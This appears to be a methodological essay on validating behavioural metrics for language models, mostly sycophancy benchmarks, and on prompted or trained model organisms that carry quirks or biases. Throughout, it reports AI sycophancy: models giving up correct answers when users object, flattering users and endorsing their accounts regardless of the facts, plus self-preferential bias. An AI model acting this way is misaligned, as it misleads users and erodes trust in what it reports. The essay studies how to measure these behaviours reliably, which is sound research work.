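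Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged all five sets of replies, so a general preference for its own writing can't easily explain the ranking. But if the model is wrong about some aspect of good support, the same mistake may affect both its "gold standard" replies and its scores. The test gives no direct evidence about the other judges on the panel, because none of them scored the five versions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the predictions themselves and didn't register them, and that other prompts might have produced a different ranking.

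### What else the modification changes

A prompted model organism has its instructions in context throughout the conversation, and they can affect its replies in ways that have little to do with the behaviour. A model told to defend inanimate objects may repeat phrases from its prompt or bring up objects' feelings when the user asks for a train time. The judge can then recognise the instructions from the replies without seeing the prompt.

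*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of this kind of spillover. The researchers gave small language models, of about a billion parameters, harmless quirks such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, unmodified models showed the behaviour 0.02% of the time and models trained to have the quirk showed it 0.14% of the time. Models prompted to have the quirk showed it up to 12.5% of the time, even after the researchers had revised the prompts to prevent this.

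The study's main finding is that organisms with the same behaviour can give very different results depending on how they acquired it. The researchers trained 61 organisms with three quirks, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' internal activity. One of their tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's activity in words. It led to the right quirk in 41% of attempts with these organisms, and in 16% of attempts with new models that were trained on the organisms' transcripts and showed the behaviour at similar rates.

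Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect, and the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk or the base model.

These tools examine a model's internals, whereas Bloom's judge reads only what the model writes. The results therefore don't show that behavioural metrics depend on training as much as the tools do. But one check does suggest a problem for behavioural metrics. Szablewski and colleagues had a language model read ordinary replies on unrelated subjects and guess the quirk. It almost always failed, except with a group of submarine organisms that had learned the quirk from invented documents, such as news articles. A judge could have told those organisms from the baseline without seeing any conversation about the military.

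The ten organisms that Gupta and colleagues already have can serve as controls for one another. For example, a researcher could run the flattery test on the pep organism and the pep test on the flattery organism. If the flattery score rises almost as much for the pep organism as for the flattery organism, the judge is responding to tone, or to the presence of any unusual instruction. Running all ten tests on all ten organisms would give a table much like Campbell and Fiske's, in which the high scores should lie on the diagonal.

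### Criteria for a good organism

Several of these problems come from making organisms with only one aim, that the behaviour should appear. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, list eleven earlier projects that all reported how often the behaviour occurred. None of them fully reported how well the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria:

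- **The behaviour is there, and only where it should be.** The organism shows it often when the trigger is present and rarely when the trigger is absent.
- **General ability survives.** The organism does about as well as its base model on tests of knowledge and of conversation.
- **The output looks natural.** A judge model that sees reasoning from both versions should do little better than chance at telling which version wrote it, and the differences in internal activity shouldn't give the behaviour away.

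They found that existing organisms often fall short. Two of the cake-baking organisms from the *Lottery* study each stated false facts about baking roughly 71% of the time. When asked an ordinary question, one answered normally and the other repeated itself. A metric that was meant to detect false beliefs but responded to clumsy writing would still separate the second organism from its baseline, and so would pass the test.

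Wang and colleagues also trained their own organisms, which give biased answers to medical questions. One is more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman. For each bias, they wrote questions with the trigger and matching questions without it. The questions are multiple-choice, so counting the biased answers doesn't require a judge model. This is an advantage over Bloom's organisms, for which the evidence that the groups differ comes from another judge model. Jia and colleagues' two models also lacked evidence independent of judges, since their ranking by faithfulness depended on judges deciding whether they mentioned a hint.

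They recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on examples to imitate, because this preserved more of the base model's medical knowledge. They advise against mixing ordinary chat into the training data because, in their tests, this made the reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Other researchers had suggested mixing in chat to make model organisms more natural.

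The criteria are for testing interpretability tools, and Wang and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for them without making organisms more realistic. For testing a behavioural metric, the most useful criteria are probably that the output is natural and that the behaviour disappears without its trigger. Prompted organisms keep the base model's abilities more easily because their weights don't change, but judging by the spillover that Szablewski and colleagues measured, they will often still show the behaviour without its trigger.

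### The range a validation covers

Even a perfect model organism is usually an extreme case. Suppose a model prompted to flatter users does so in 90% of conversations, and its baseline does so in 5%. A researcher runs 50 conversations with each, and we assume for now that her judge makes no mistakes. She then uses the same metric, again with 50 conversations each, to compare two ordinary chatbots with true rates of 5% and 8%.

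| | 90% against 5% | 8% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flattering conversations | 45 and 2.5 | 4 and 2.5 |
| True difference | 85 points | 3 points |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±10 points | ±10 points |
| Conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | About 5 | More than 1,000 |

The metric passes its validation easily, but it can't reliably distinguish a chatbot that flatters users in 5% of conversations from one that does so in 8%. In about a third of such comparisons, the chatbot with the 8% rate will produce no more conversations with flattery than the other one. The difference could still matter a great deal to someone with a million users.

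Running more conversations solves this problem only if the judge detects mild flattery as well as it detects the organism's. Let s be the share of flattering conversations that the judge catches and f the share of the others that it flags by mistake. If p is the true rate, then

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose f is 4%, and the judge detects 95% of the organism's blatant flattery but only 40% of the subtler kind found in ordinary chatbots. The organism's measured rate is about 86%, so the validation still looks excellent. The two chatbots' measured rates are 5.8% and 6.9%. The gap between them has shrunk from 3 points to about 1, and detecting it takes around 8,000 conversations with each chatbot.

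Adding more conversations won't help if the judge makes more mistakes with one chatbot than with the other. If the 5% chatbot has a gushing style that raises its f to 7%, its measured rate rises to 8.7%, making it look worse than the chatbot that flatters more.

Some of Bloom's organisms were less extreme, with rates well below 50%. But people often want to compare models whose rates are closer together than those in its validation. In Anthropic's chart, most GPT models have rates between 53% and 61% for self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favour its own work when it should be neutral. With 300 conversations per model, the margin of error for a difference between two of these models is about 8 points, even if the conversations are independent.

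Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined this bias more closely in four Claude models. Bloom ranked the four in the same order as Anthropic's earlier test, although the seed contained examples modelled on that test. When the team varied how much Bloom's own models reasoned, Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the other three shifted considerably. The metric identified the least biased model more reliably than it ordered the rest.

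Weaker organisms would extend the range of the validation. Wang and colleagues make them by averaging the weights of an organism and its base model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

Setting q to 1 gives the full organism, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. The behaviour doesn't weaken in proportion to q. In one organism with an age bias, the rate was 72% at q = 1, about 75% at q = 0.8, and below the study's minimum at q = 0.6. A researcher testing a metric would therefore have to measure the behaviour at each value of q by some other means.

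A researcher can test a metric against different known rates of flattery without building new models. She could take 1,000 transcripts that human readers have judged free of flattery and make two versions of the set, replacing 50 transcripts with flattering ones in the first and 80 in the second. The true rates are then 5% and 8%. If the flattering transcripts come from a model built to flatter in 90% of its replies, she learns only whether the metric can count blatant cases. To learn whether it works on the kind of flattery that users are likely to meet, she could instead use mild examples from ordinary chatbots that several readers agreed were flattering.

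## Sycophancy: several metrics under one name

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours, so readers can agree that a reply is flattering and still disagree about whether it is sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject. In 44 of them, sycophancy included contradicting a correct answer to match a user's mistake. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one covered subtler deference, such as quietly lowering the standard for someone's work.

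### What each metric compares

The first two contrasts below come from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who studied sycophancy in five assistants on free-form tasks, as described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). The other two come from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personal advice.

| Metric | Contrast | Predicted difference | Nuisance variable |
|---|---|---|---|
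| Caving | The model's answer before and after the user objects | The model gives up a correct answer | Justified updating |
| Favouring the user's work | The same text with and without the user's claim to have written it | The user's text gets a higher rating | Politeness to authors |
| Preserving self-image | A model's advice and a person's advice on the same problem | The model validates and hedges more, and questions the user's account less | Warmth |
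| Taking the user's side | One quarrel told from each side | The model clears both people | Leniency |

The first behaviour is caving, in which a model changes its answer after a user objects. Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest year, and the model says Mercury. The user writes, "I think you are wrong. Are you sure?", and the model switches to Venus. The switch looks sycophantic because the objection contained no evidence. But if the model had started with Venus and switched to Mercury, the same objection would have led to a useful correction.

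*SycEval*, a benchmark of mathematics and medical questions, counts switches from wrong to right answers as well as from right to wrong. It reports sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but about three-quarters of those switches led to the right answer. The models may have checked their work after the user objected, or they may have given in to a user who happened to be right, and the rate can't distinguish the two. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by focusing on switches from right to wrong. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* also measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

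*FIGS* reran SycEval's strongest objection on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o, the grader SycEval used, flagged 93 of the replies as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 of the same replies. The FIGS judge rated 20 of those 40 as not sycophantic. Manual review of all 20 found that the model had corrected a wrong answer in nine. In the other eleven, it had kept its correct answer but worded it differently from the reference, and the grader had marked it wrong.

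The wording of the objection can also differ between conditions that are meant to differ only in timing. SycEval reports that models cave more when the user objects before the model answers than after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that in the two mildest kinds of objection, only the early version names an answer ("I think the answer is C"). They added a named answer to the late version and tested three small models, two of them in two formats. Naming an answer made the models 14 to 49 percentage points more likely to give the answer the user had asserted. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons.

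For the authorship metric, a user pastes in a short argument for a new cycle lane and asks for a rating out of 10. The model gives it 8 when the user says "I wrote this" and 6 when the user says "I found this online". The text is identical, so its quality can't explain the gap. Politeness could explain it, because people are gentler with an author than with a stranger's work, and a model may have learned to do the same with any author. A third version could say that a colleague wrote the argument and will read the reply. If that also gets an 8, the model gives higher ratings to authors in general, not only to its user.

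### Self-image and the ELEPHANT scores

Cheng and colleagues wanted a metric for requests that have no right answer. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain around others. In one example, a user has been pretending to be broke and unemployed to a partner of two years, and asks whether that was wrong. GPT-4o does not fault the user and attributes the pretence to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

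Three judges, all versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, hedges instead of giving clear guidance, and accepts the user's framing of the problem. The score for each is

score = (1/n) Σ (1 if the model's reply is flagged − 1 if the human reply is flagged)

with 0 in place of 1 when the judge doesn't flag the reply. On about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, which gives a score of 0.50. The gaps were 63 points for hedging and 28 for framing.

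Subtracting the human rate gives the score a sensible zero, but it doesn't help compare models. The human replies are the same for every model, so the subtraction lowers all the scores by the same amount. A warmer model will still get a higher validation score, whether or not its warmth is excessive.

*FIGS* tested this by having GPT-5.6 Luna write two equally warm replies to each of 50 ELEPHANT prompts. One reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. The validation judge flagged 100% of the supported replies and 96% of the endorsements. The framing judge distinguished them better, flagging 10% and 88%. In a second experiment, however, it flagged 70% of warm replies that Luna had written to reach the supported conclusion. Those replies fit almost the same description as the supported replies in the first experiment, so the framing score evidently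 depends a lot on how a reply is written.

Luna also wrote 200 curt replies that offered no sympathy and challenged the user wherever possible. ELEPHANT's judges flagged 2.5% of them for validation, none for hedging and 19% for framing. The FIGS judge rated 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared, which was sometimes a bereavement. Training a chatbot to minimise ELEPHANT's scores might therefore make it cold. All these replies came from one model. The FIGS developers don't treat their own judge as ground truth or claim that ELEPHANT ranks models wrongly.

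Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation is sometimes appropriate, but their human check, which they report under construct validity, doesn't address when it is. Three annotators labelled 450 examples, and GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time on each dimension. This shows that the judges can recognise validation, hedging and accepted framing, but not that these features amount to sycophancy in a given reply.

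Their moral test has a stronger design. They took 1,591 posts in which people on a Reddit forum asked whether they were in the wrong and readers said they were not. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's side. A model that judges the quarrel consistently should clear only one of the two narrators, but on average the models cleared both in 48% of pairs.

Leniency could produce that number too. A model that cleared 70% of posters at random would clear both sides in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. A researcher could distinguish leniency from deference to the user by telling both stories in the third person and asking who was at fault. A lenient model would still often clear both sides, whereas a model that defers to its user should do so less often, because neither side is presented as the user.

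### Do the metrics agree?

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. This reversal is less striking because the benchmarks tested different models, Gemini 1.5 Pro in SycEval and Gemini 1.5 Flash in ELEPHANT. SycEval also compared only three models, and their rates were close, from 56.71% to 62.47%.

Syco-bench, by Tim Duffy, provides a better comparison because it gives the same models four tests. They measure how far a model sides with the user against a friend, how far its position follows the user's, how much it favours an idea attributed to the user over one attributed to someone else, and how readily it goes along with delusions. Models differ substantially on each test, but Duffy describes the relationships between the tests as generally weak. The later benchmark *PARROT* (2025) reports that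 the correlations are below 0.3. Such figures are imprecise unless they cover many models. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 would run from about −0.25 to 0.70.

Even metrics of the same kind can give different results. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares seven metrics of how models answer questions when a user offers an opinion. Its sycophancy rate and its regression rate, which concerns questions the model first answered correctly, correlate at only 0.51 across models. The paper concludes that the metrics are related but not interchangeable.

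Accuracy may account for most of that relationship. It correlates at −0.73 with the sycophancy rate and −0.80 with the regression rate. If accuracy were the only thing connecting the two rates, they would correlate at (−0.73) × (−0.80) = 0.58, slightly more than the 0.51 observed. The partial correlation controlling for accuracy is about −0.2. Knowing the answer is a real reason to resist pressure, so controlling for accuracy may also remove some genuine sycophancy. Still, the result shows no sign of a shared tendency to give in beyond what the models' accuracy would predict. Bentham and colleagues found that accuracy was also a nuisance variable in the faithfulness metric.

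### Passing every check and ranking models differently

Each of these metrics could pass an expected-direction check of the kind that Bloom's developers ran, with a system prompt telling the model to please its user. Suppose a researcher gives that prompt to two chatbots and gets these invented results:

| | Caves when challenged | Validates the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 70% |
| Chatbot A, told to please | 40% | 95% |
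| Chatbot B | 25% | 30% |
| Chatbot B, told to please | 60% | 80% |

Both metrics rise in both chatbots, so both metrics pass the check. But B ranks as more sycophantic by caving rate, and A by validation rate. The check compares a chatbot with an altered version of itself, while a ranking compares chatbots that differ in training, accuracy and house style. An instruction to please the user probably raises both caving and validation. Ordinary training doesn't have to raise both, because a developer can teach a model to defend its factual claims and also to be warm.

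### Noise, separate behaviours or faulty metrics

One reading of the weak correlations is that there is a single tendency and the tests measure it noisily. If two tests measure exactly the same thing, the correlation between them should be about

√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests with a reliability of 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.8. For correlations to fall below 0.3, the reliabilities would have to average less than 0.3, which is very poor. Some noise is likely, given how much rewording changes sycophancy scores. Running each test twice with new questions would show whether there is enough noise to explain the low correlations. If two runs of the same test correlate at 0.8 and different tests still correlate at 0.3, noise is not the explanation.

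The tests may instead measure distinct behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that models represent sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each independently. This is good evidence that those two behaviours, at least, don't share a single mechanism. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that several combinations of traits could each produce sycophancy. So far they have only compared directions in the internal activity of four small models, where the direction for sycophancy was most similar to the one for extraversion, so their results don't yet test the proposal.

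Experts also apply the word differently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Giving up a correct answer under pressure got the highest average rating. Both open and subtle behaviours directed at the user's positions averaged above 1. Open behaviours directed at the user as a person, such as unwarranted praise, averaged 1.15, but subtle ones, such as a deferential tone, averaged only 0.14.

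One expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, while the average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.960. Averaging produces this gap automatically. With a single-rater reliability of 0.184, the standard formula gives 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.96. The gap therefore does not itself support the conclusion Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues draw from it, that the construct is fragmented. The single-rater figure is more informative, but it reflects carelessness and differences in how people use a seven-point scale as well as real disagreement about what counts as sycophancy.

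The remaining possibility is that some of the metrics are faulty, which Duffy allows for in his own tests. The evidence of a fault is strongest for SycEval's overall rate, because a metric that counts corrections as sycophancy would be faulty under either of the other readings. ELEPHANT's validation score seems to measure validation properly, and the only doubt is whether validating more than people do amounts to sycophancy.

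These interpretations can all be partly true. On present evidence, a lower caving rate gives little reason to expect less flattery, so a developer who reports that a new model is "less sycophantic" should say which behaviour became rarer.

### Building a scale from people's ratings

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) based their measure on how people perceive replies rather than on a definition of the right answer. They collected descriptions of sycophancy from dictionaries and research, sorted them into nine themes, such as deference and hedging, and wrote 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour. In three studies, people then read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each statement.

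In the first study, 291 people each read one of 16 conversations about stress taken from a study of empathy. The chatbots hardly ever disagreed with anyone, so the researchers had to leave the statements about disagreement out of the analysis. They also dropped statements about sincerity, which did not fit with the rest and caused problems in the reliability calculations, although several dictionaries include insincerity in the definition of sycophancy. They kept eight statements that each belonged clearly to one factor.

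For the second study, they put back eight statements that they considered theoretically important, including the ones about disagreement. Another 291 people read new conversations about moral or personal matters, in which the chatbot had been instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Eight statements remained, in three groups named Uncritical Agreement, Obsequiousness and Excitement. Cronbach's alpha for the whole scale was 0.86.

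The third study tested that structure on 295 people and different conversations from the same pool. Three factors fitted clearly better than one. One of the usual measures of fit missed its cut-off, mainly because "Disagreed with A's points" and "Questioned A's assumptions" mean nearly the same thing. (A is the user, and both statements count in reverse.)

In a fourth study, three judge models applied the scale to all 838 conversations in the pool. This table compares the flattering and challenging chatbots by the gap between their average scores, and adds two correlations from the human ratings:

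| Factor | Gap, people (studies 2 and 3) | Gap, judge models | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | 1.76, 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65, 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.42, 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |

Rehani and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of chatbot as discriminant validity, but comparing them is a known-groups test. The test is also easy to pass, because the low-sycophancy chatbots were told to challenge the user, not just to avoid flattery, and two of the three statements for Uncritical Agreement are about whether the chatbot disagreed or questioned anything. Those statements don't measure whether the agreement was deserved.

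The discriminant evidence comes from the correlations, and it is mixed. Obsequiousness looks distinct from empathy. Excitement correlates at 0.45 with empathy but at only 0.26 to 0.37 with the other two factors, the pattern that led Campbell and Fiske to doubt the old test of social intelligence. People also saw little difference in excitement between the flattering and the challenging chatbots. Rehani and colleagues suspect excitement may be the least necessary part of sycophancy, and a total without its two statements would probably be a better measure.

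The scale still lacks convergent evidence from another method. The same people rated sycophancy, empathy and trust after reading one conversation, so a general liking for the chatbot could have affected all three ratings. Rehani and colleagues report no comparison with ELEPHANT's scores or with how often the same chatbots give in when challenged.

They conclude that judge models can do what human raters do. All three judges separated the two kinds of chatbot, but the gap in their Excitement ratings was about five times as large as the gap in people's ratings. The judges may have rated every statement based on one overall impression of each chatbot, as the emotional-support judge in Huang and colleagues' study could have done. The paper's methods and discussion sections also name different versions of the three judges, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

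### When people like the flattery

Human ratings provide evidence about which behaviours people themselves distinguish, which ELEPHANT's dimensions do not. Readers distinguished enthusiasm from ingratiation, and trusted a chatbot more when it was enthusiastic and less when it was ingratiating. A metric that combines all warmth into one score would miss this difference.

The raters in the three studies, however, were reading someone else's conversation. Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be less visible to the person receiving it, because praise for one's own idea can seem like a fair assessment. One could test this by having the user and an outsider rate the same reply. If the user rated it as less flattering, it still wouldn't be clear who was right unless someone had already judged the idea on its merits.

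Skilful flattery makes the problem worse. A chatbot that says "What a brilliant question!" in every reply will score high on Obsequiousness. One that finds believable reasons to admire each user's plan may come across as pleasantly enthusiastic and score lower, even if it misleads people more. Training on users' approval would tend to produce the second kind. In the survey by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 74.5% of the experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies.

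Rehani and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people preferred talking to sycophantic chatbots and held more extreme attitudes afterwards. The experimenters had to measure those attitudes directly, because asking people how much they liked or trusted the chatbot would not have revealed the change.

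## What full validation would require

Measuring people's attitudes directly, as Rathje and colleagues did, is one of the last and most expensive steps in validating a sycophancy metric, so a researcher would want cheaper evidence first. The table lists nine kinds of evidence in the order she would gather them, using the judge model's 0-to-10 rating as the example.

| Evidence | Procedure | Result that counts against the metric |
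|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a definition and apply it to clear and borderline replies | Readers who have only the definition disagree about clear cases |
| Coverage | List the situations where sycophancy occurs and sample from each | The order of chatbots changes when she adds a missing situation |
| Reliability | Repeat the test with the same replies, then with new ones | Repeats differ as much as chatbots do |
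| Predicted differences | Change the sycophancy, and separately change only length or tone | Length or tone alone moves the score as far |
| Stability | Reword prompts and replies without changing their meaning | Rewording moves the score as far as sycophancy does |
| Agreement with other methods | Compare the rating with a measure that uses no judge model | Two reliable measures barely correlate |
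| Separation from other constructs | Measure warmth and accuracy in the same chatbots | The rating follows warmth more closely than it follows other measures of sycophancy |
| Same meaning across models | Compare replies from different chatbots that people find equally sycophantic | The judge scores one chatbot's replies higher |
| Real use | Compare scores with what users receive | Chatbots with lower scores treat users no better |

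The order also makes the later results easier to interpret. If the rating shifts by two points between repeats, a weak correlation with another measure could be due to noise alone.

### Definition, coverage and reliability

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose a protocol for validating measures computed from text. It starts with three sets of agreed examples: high, low and borderline. For the borderline examples, the researcher has to settle questions that a dictionary definition leaves open. Suppose a man whose dog has died mentions two weeks of symptoms and asks a chatbot whether he should have gone to the vet sooner. The chatbot tells him that he couldn't have known. The researcher has to decide whether that is sycophancy or kindness before she sees how the judge rates it.

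The mix of messages in a test can determine which chatbot looks worse. Suppose chatbot A gives in to users in 10% of factual disputes and flatters them in 70% of requests for feedback, while chatbot B gives in in 25% of disputes and flatters in 30% of requests. If four-fifths of the test messages are factual disputes, A's overall rate is 22% and B's is 26%. If half are, A's is 40% and B's is 27.5%. Both tests could be perfectly repeatable and still rank the chatbots differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, makes the same point about benchmarks whose scores are reproducible but leave out part of the construct. The researcher should either base the mix on records of real use or report the two rates separately.

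For reliability, Li and colleagues recommend an intraclass correlation, which counts a consistent difference between judges' scores as disagreement. If one judge rates every reply two points higher than another, the ordinary correlation between their ratings is still 1. By a common rule of thumb, an intraclass correlation of 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent.

### A matrix of two behaviours and two methods

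Even if the predicted differences appear and the rating passes its stability checks, a researcher still has little evidence about how well the rating compares ordinary chatbots. To get that evidence, she can use the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959.

Suppose she measures sycophancy and warmth in 40 chatbots, each in two ways. In the first method, a judge model rates ordinary replies. In the second, people count specific choices in replies to fixed prompts. For sycophancy, they count how much more often a chatbot endorses a plan when the user favours it than when the user opposes it. For warmth, they count how often it acknowledges a bad day that the user mentions in passing. These are her invented correlations across the 40 chatbots, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

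| | Sycophancy, judge | Warmth, judge | Sycophancy, counts | Warmth, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, judge | (0.92) | | | |
| Warmth, judge | 0.78 | (0.90) | | |
| Sycophancy, counts | 0.28 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Warmth, counts | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.12 | (0.82) |

The judge's sycophancy rating had already passed a test of whether it moves in the predicted direction. When chatbots were told to flatter their users, the rating rose in 48 of 50 pairs, from 4.1 to 8.3 on average.

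Campbell and Fiske would first look at the correlation between the two measures of sycophancy. It should be well above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, but it is only 0.28. It should also be higher than the correlations between different behaviours measured by different methods. But the judge's sycophancy rating correlates at 0.45 with the count of warm acknowledgements, so it appears to predict warmth better than sycophancy. Finally, the correlation between the two sycophancy measures should be higher than the correlation between different behaviours measured by the same method, but the judge's two ratings correlate at 0.78.

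Noise can't explain this. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without measurement error:

0.28 / √(0.92 × 0.80) = 0.33

0.78 / √(0.92 × 0.90) = 0.86

The judge's ratings of sycophancy and warmth are therefore nearly the same rating. The direction check missed this because telling a chatbot to flatter also makes it warmer, so a rating of warmth rises too. Among ordinary chatbots, the warm ones are not especially sycophantic by the counts (0.12), and the sycophancy rating ranks these chatbots incorrectly.

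With 40 chatbots, the 95% interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.03 to 0.54, and the one around 0.45 from 0.16 to 0.67. The difference between these two correlations is therefore weak evidence, and confirming it would take several hundred chatbots. The comparison with 0.78, whose interval runs from 0.62 to 0.88, is much more reliable. Real chatbots also come in families with similar training, so the intervals should be wider than these.

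### What published matrices contain

Some published multitrait-multimethod matrices use methods that are too similar for the comparison to be useful. Contreras reports one for his 25 models, but it correlates his own questionnaire with a Big Five questionnaire. Both are self-reports, so agreement between them could come from the shared method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models in general, with direct, paraphrased and translated prompts as the methods. Direct and paraphrased prompts are so similar that agreement between them is mainly evidence of reliability.

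*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two more distinct methods of deriving psychological profiles from text. Their measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The paper adds that correlations between different traits were similarly low, so neither method systematically confuses one trait with another. Two sets of random numbers would give the same pattern, so it is little evidence that either method measures the intended traits.

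The correlations in *EviDial* (2026) look much better. It examines whether there is enough evidence to assess each of nine depression symptoms, under five protocols. The same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, and different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. But the paper cautions that these correlations do not independently confirm construct validity.

Comparisons between existing benchmarks provide a rougher check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a 2026 study of 56 benchmarks, compared how benchmarks with the same label rank models. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A good result on one bias benchmark is therefore little reason to expect a good result on another.

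Two capability benchmarks can agree without measuring the same ability if larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that statistical methods for extracting capabilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. A researcher who compares small and large chatbots should therefore check whether her correlations remain after controlling for size or general accuracy.

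A researcher also has to decide which controls are reasonable. Li and colleagues tried their protocol on a measure of gratitude in online comments and found that topic features could explain 78% of its variation. Under their protocol, such a high figure is a warning that the measure may reflect topic instead of gratitude. But the topic features came from word frequencies, which presumably cover words like "thanks" that people usually use to express gratitude. If a control includes the construct being measured, even a good measure will look redundant.

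### The same score in different models

A metric has measurement invariance when a given amount of the behaviour leads to the same expected score whichever model produced it:

E[score | B, model] = E[score | B]

Suppose the judge's rating is 1 + 0.8B for a plain-spoken chatbot and 2.5 + 0.8B for a gushing one, where B is the true amount of sycophancy. If the plain chatbot's true level is 5 and the gushing one's is 4, their ratings are 5.0 and 5.7, so the less sycophantic chatbot looks more sycophantic. Within each chatbot, the rating still rises with sycophancy, so a direction check on either would succeed.

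The slope can also differ between chatbots. Suppose a third chatbot flatters so subtly that its rating is 1 + 0.4B. Training that halves its sycophancy, B, from 6 to 3 would lower its rating by 1.2 points, while the same improvement in the plain chatbot would lower the rating by 2.4 points.

To test for this, the researcher could have people rate the sycophancy of a hundred replies from each chatbot, match replies with equal ratings across chatbots, and compare the judge's scores for them. A consistent gap between chatbots is evidence against the metric. The test works only if a gushing style doesn't sway people's ratings the way it sways the judge's scores, so she might first rewrite the replies in one neutral style and have people rate those versions.

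*EviDial* shows why an overall correlation can't replace this test. In its Chinese-language material, the average correlations were 0.84 for the same symptom and 0.51 for different symptoms. In its English-language material, they were 0.55 and 0.05. *EviDial* makes no claim about invariance because the sources and instruments differed along with the language.

Full invariance is rare even in surveys of people, and some survey researchers consider the usual tests too strict. A developer who only compares successive versions of one chatbot needs less invariance than someone who publishes a ranking of 40 chatbots, but she still needs to check for it because training can change a chatbot's style between versions.

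### Five criteria and a change of judge

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tried to turn requirements like these into an explicit standard. They work for a company, Confidential Core AI, and their article is a workshop paper. Their suite measures how well a model follows a written rulebook, such as OpenAI's specification for its models or an article of the EU AI Act. Each rule gets four prompts, from a direct request to adversarial pressure. A judge model marks each reply 0 for compliance, 0.5 for a marginal case or 1 for a violation. The main score is

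attainment = 1 − Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where vᵢ is the average mark for rule i, and the weight wᵢ is 5 for a strict rule and 1.5 for a softer one. Suppose a rulebook has two strict rules and one soft one. A model that breaks one strict rule in one prompt out of four and the soft rule every time scores 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 1)/11.5 = 0.76.

A metric is supposed to enter the suite only if it meets five criteria:

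| Criterion | Threshold | Result for attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Names a distinct failure that a regulator would recognise | Argued in words |
| Independence | Correlates below 0.60 with every other admitted metric | 0.17 at most |
| Sensitivity | Moves by more than 0.02 after a targeted change, in at least one model | Fell by 0.213 for GPT-4o under adversarial pressure |
| Discrimination | The 95% interval for a difference between two models excludes zero | GPT-5.5 beat GPT-4o by 0.045 to 0.137 |
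| Attribution | Moves by less than 0.05 when the judge changes | Failed |

The independence criterion excluded one of the suite's own measures, the level of pressure at which a model first breaks a rule, because it correlated with attainment at 0.71 to 0.84. The sensitivity criterion is much weaker because it doesn't require a predicted direction, and its threshold of 0.02 is smaller than the average shift from either change of judge that Rhodes and Singer tried.

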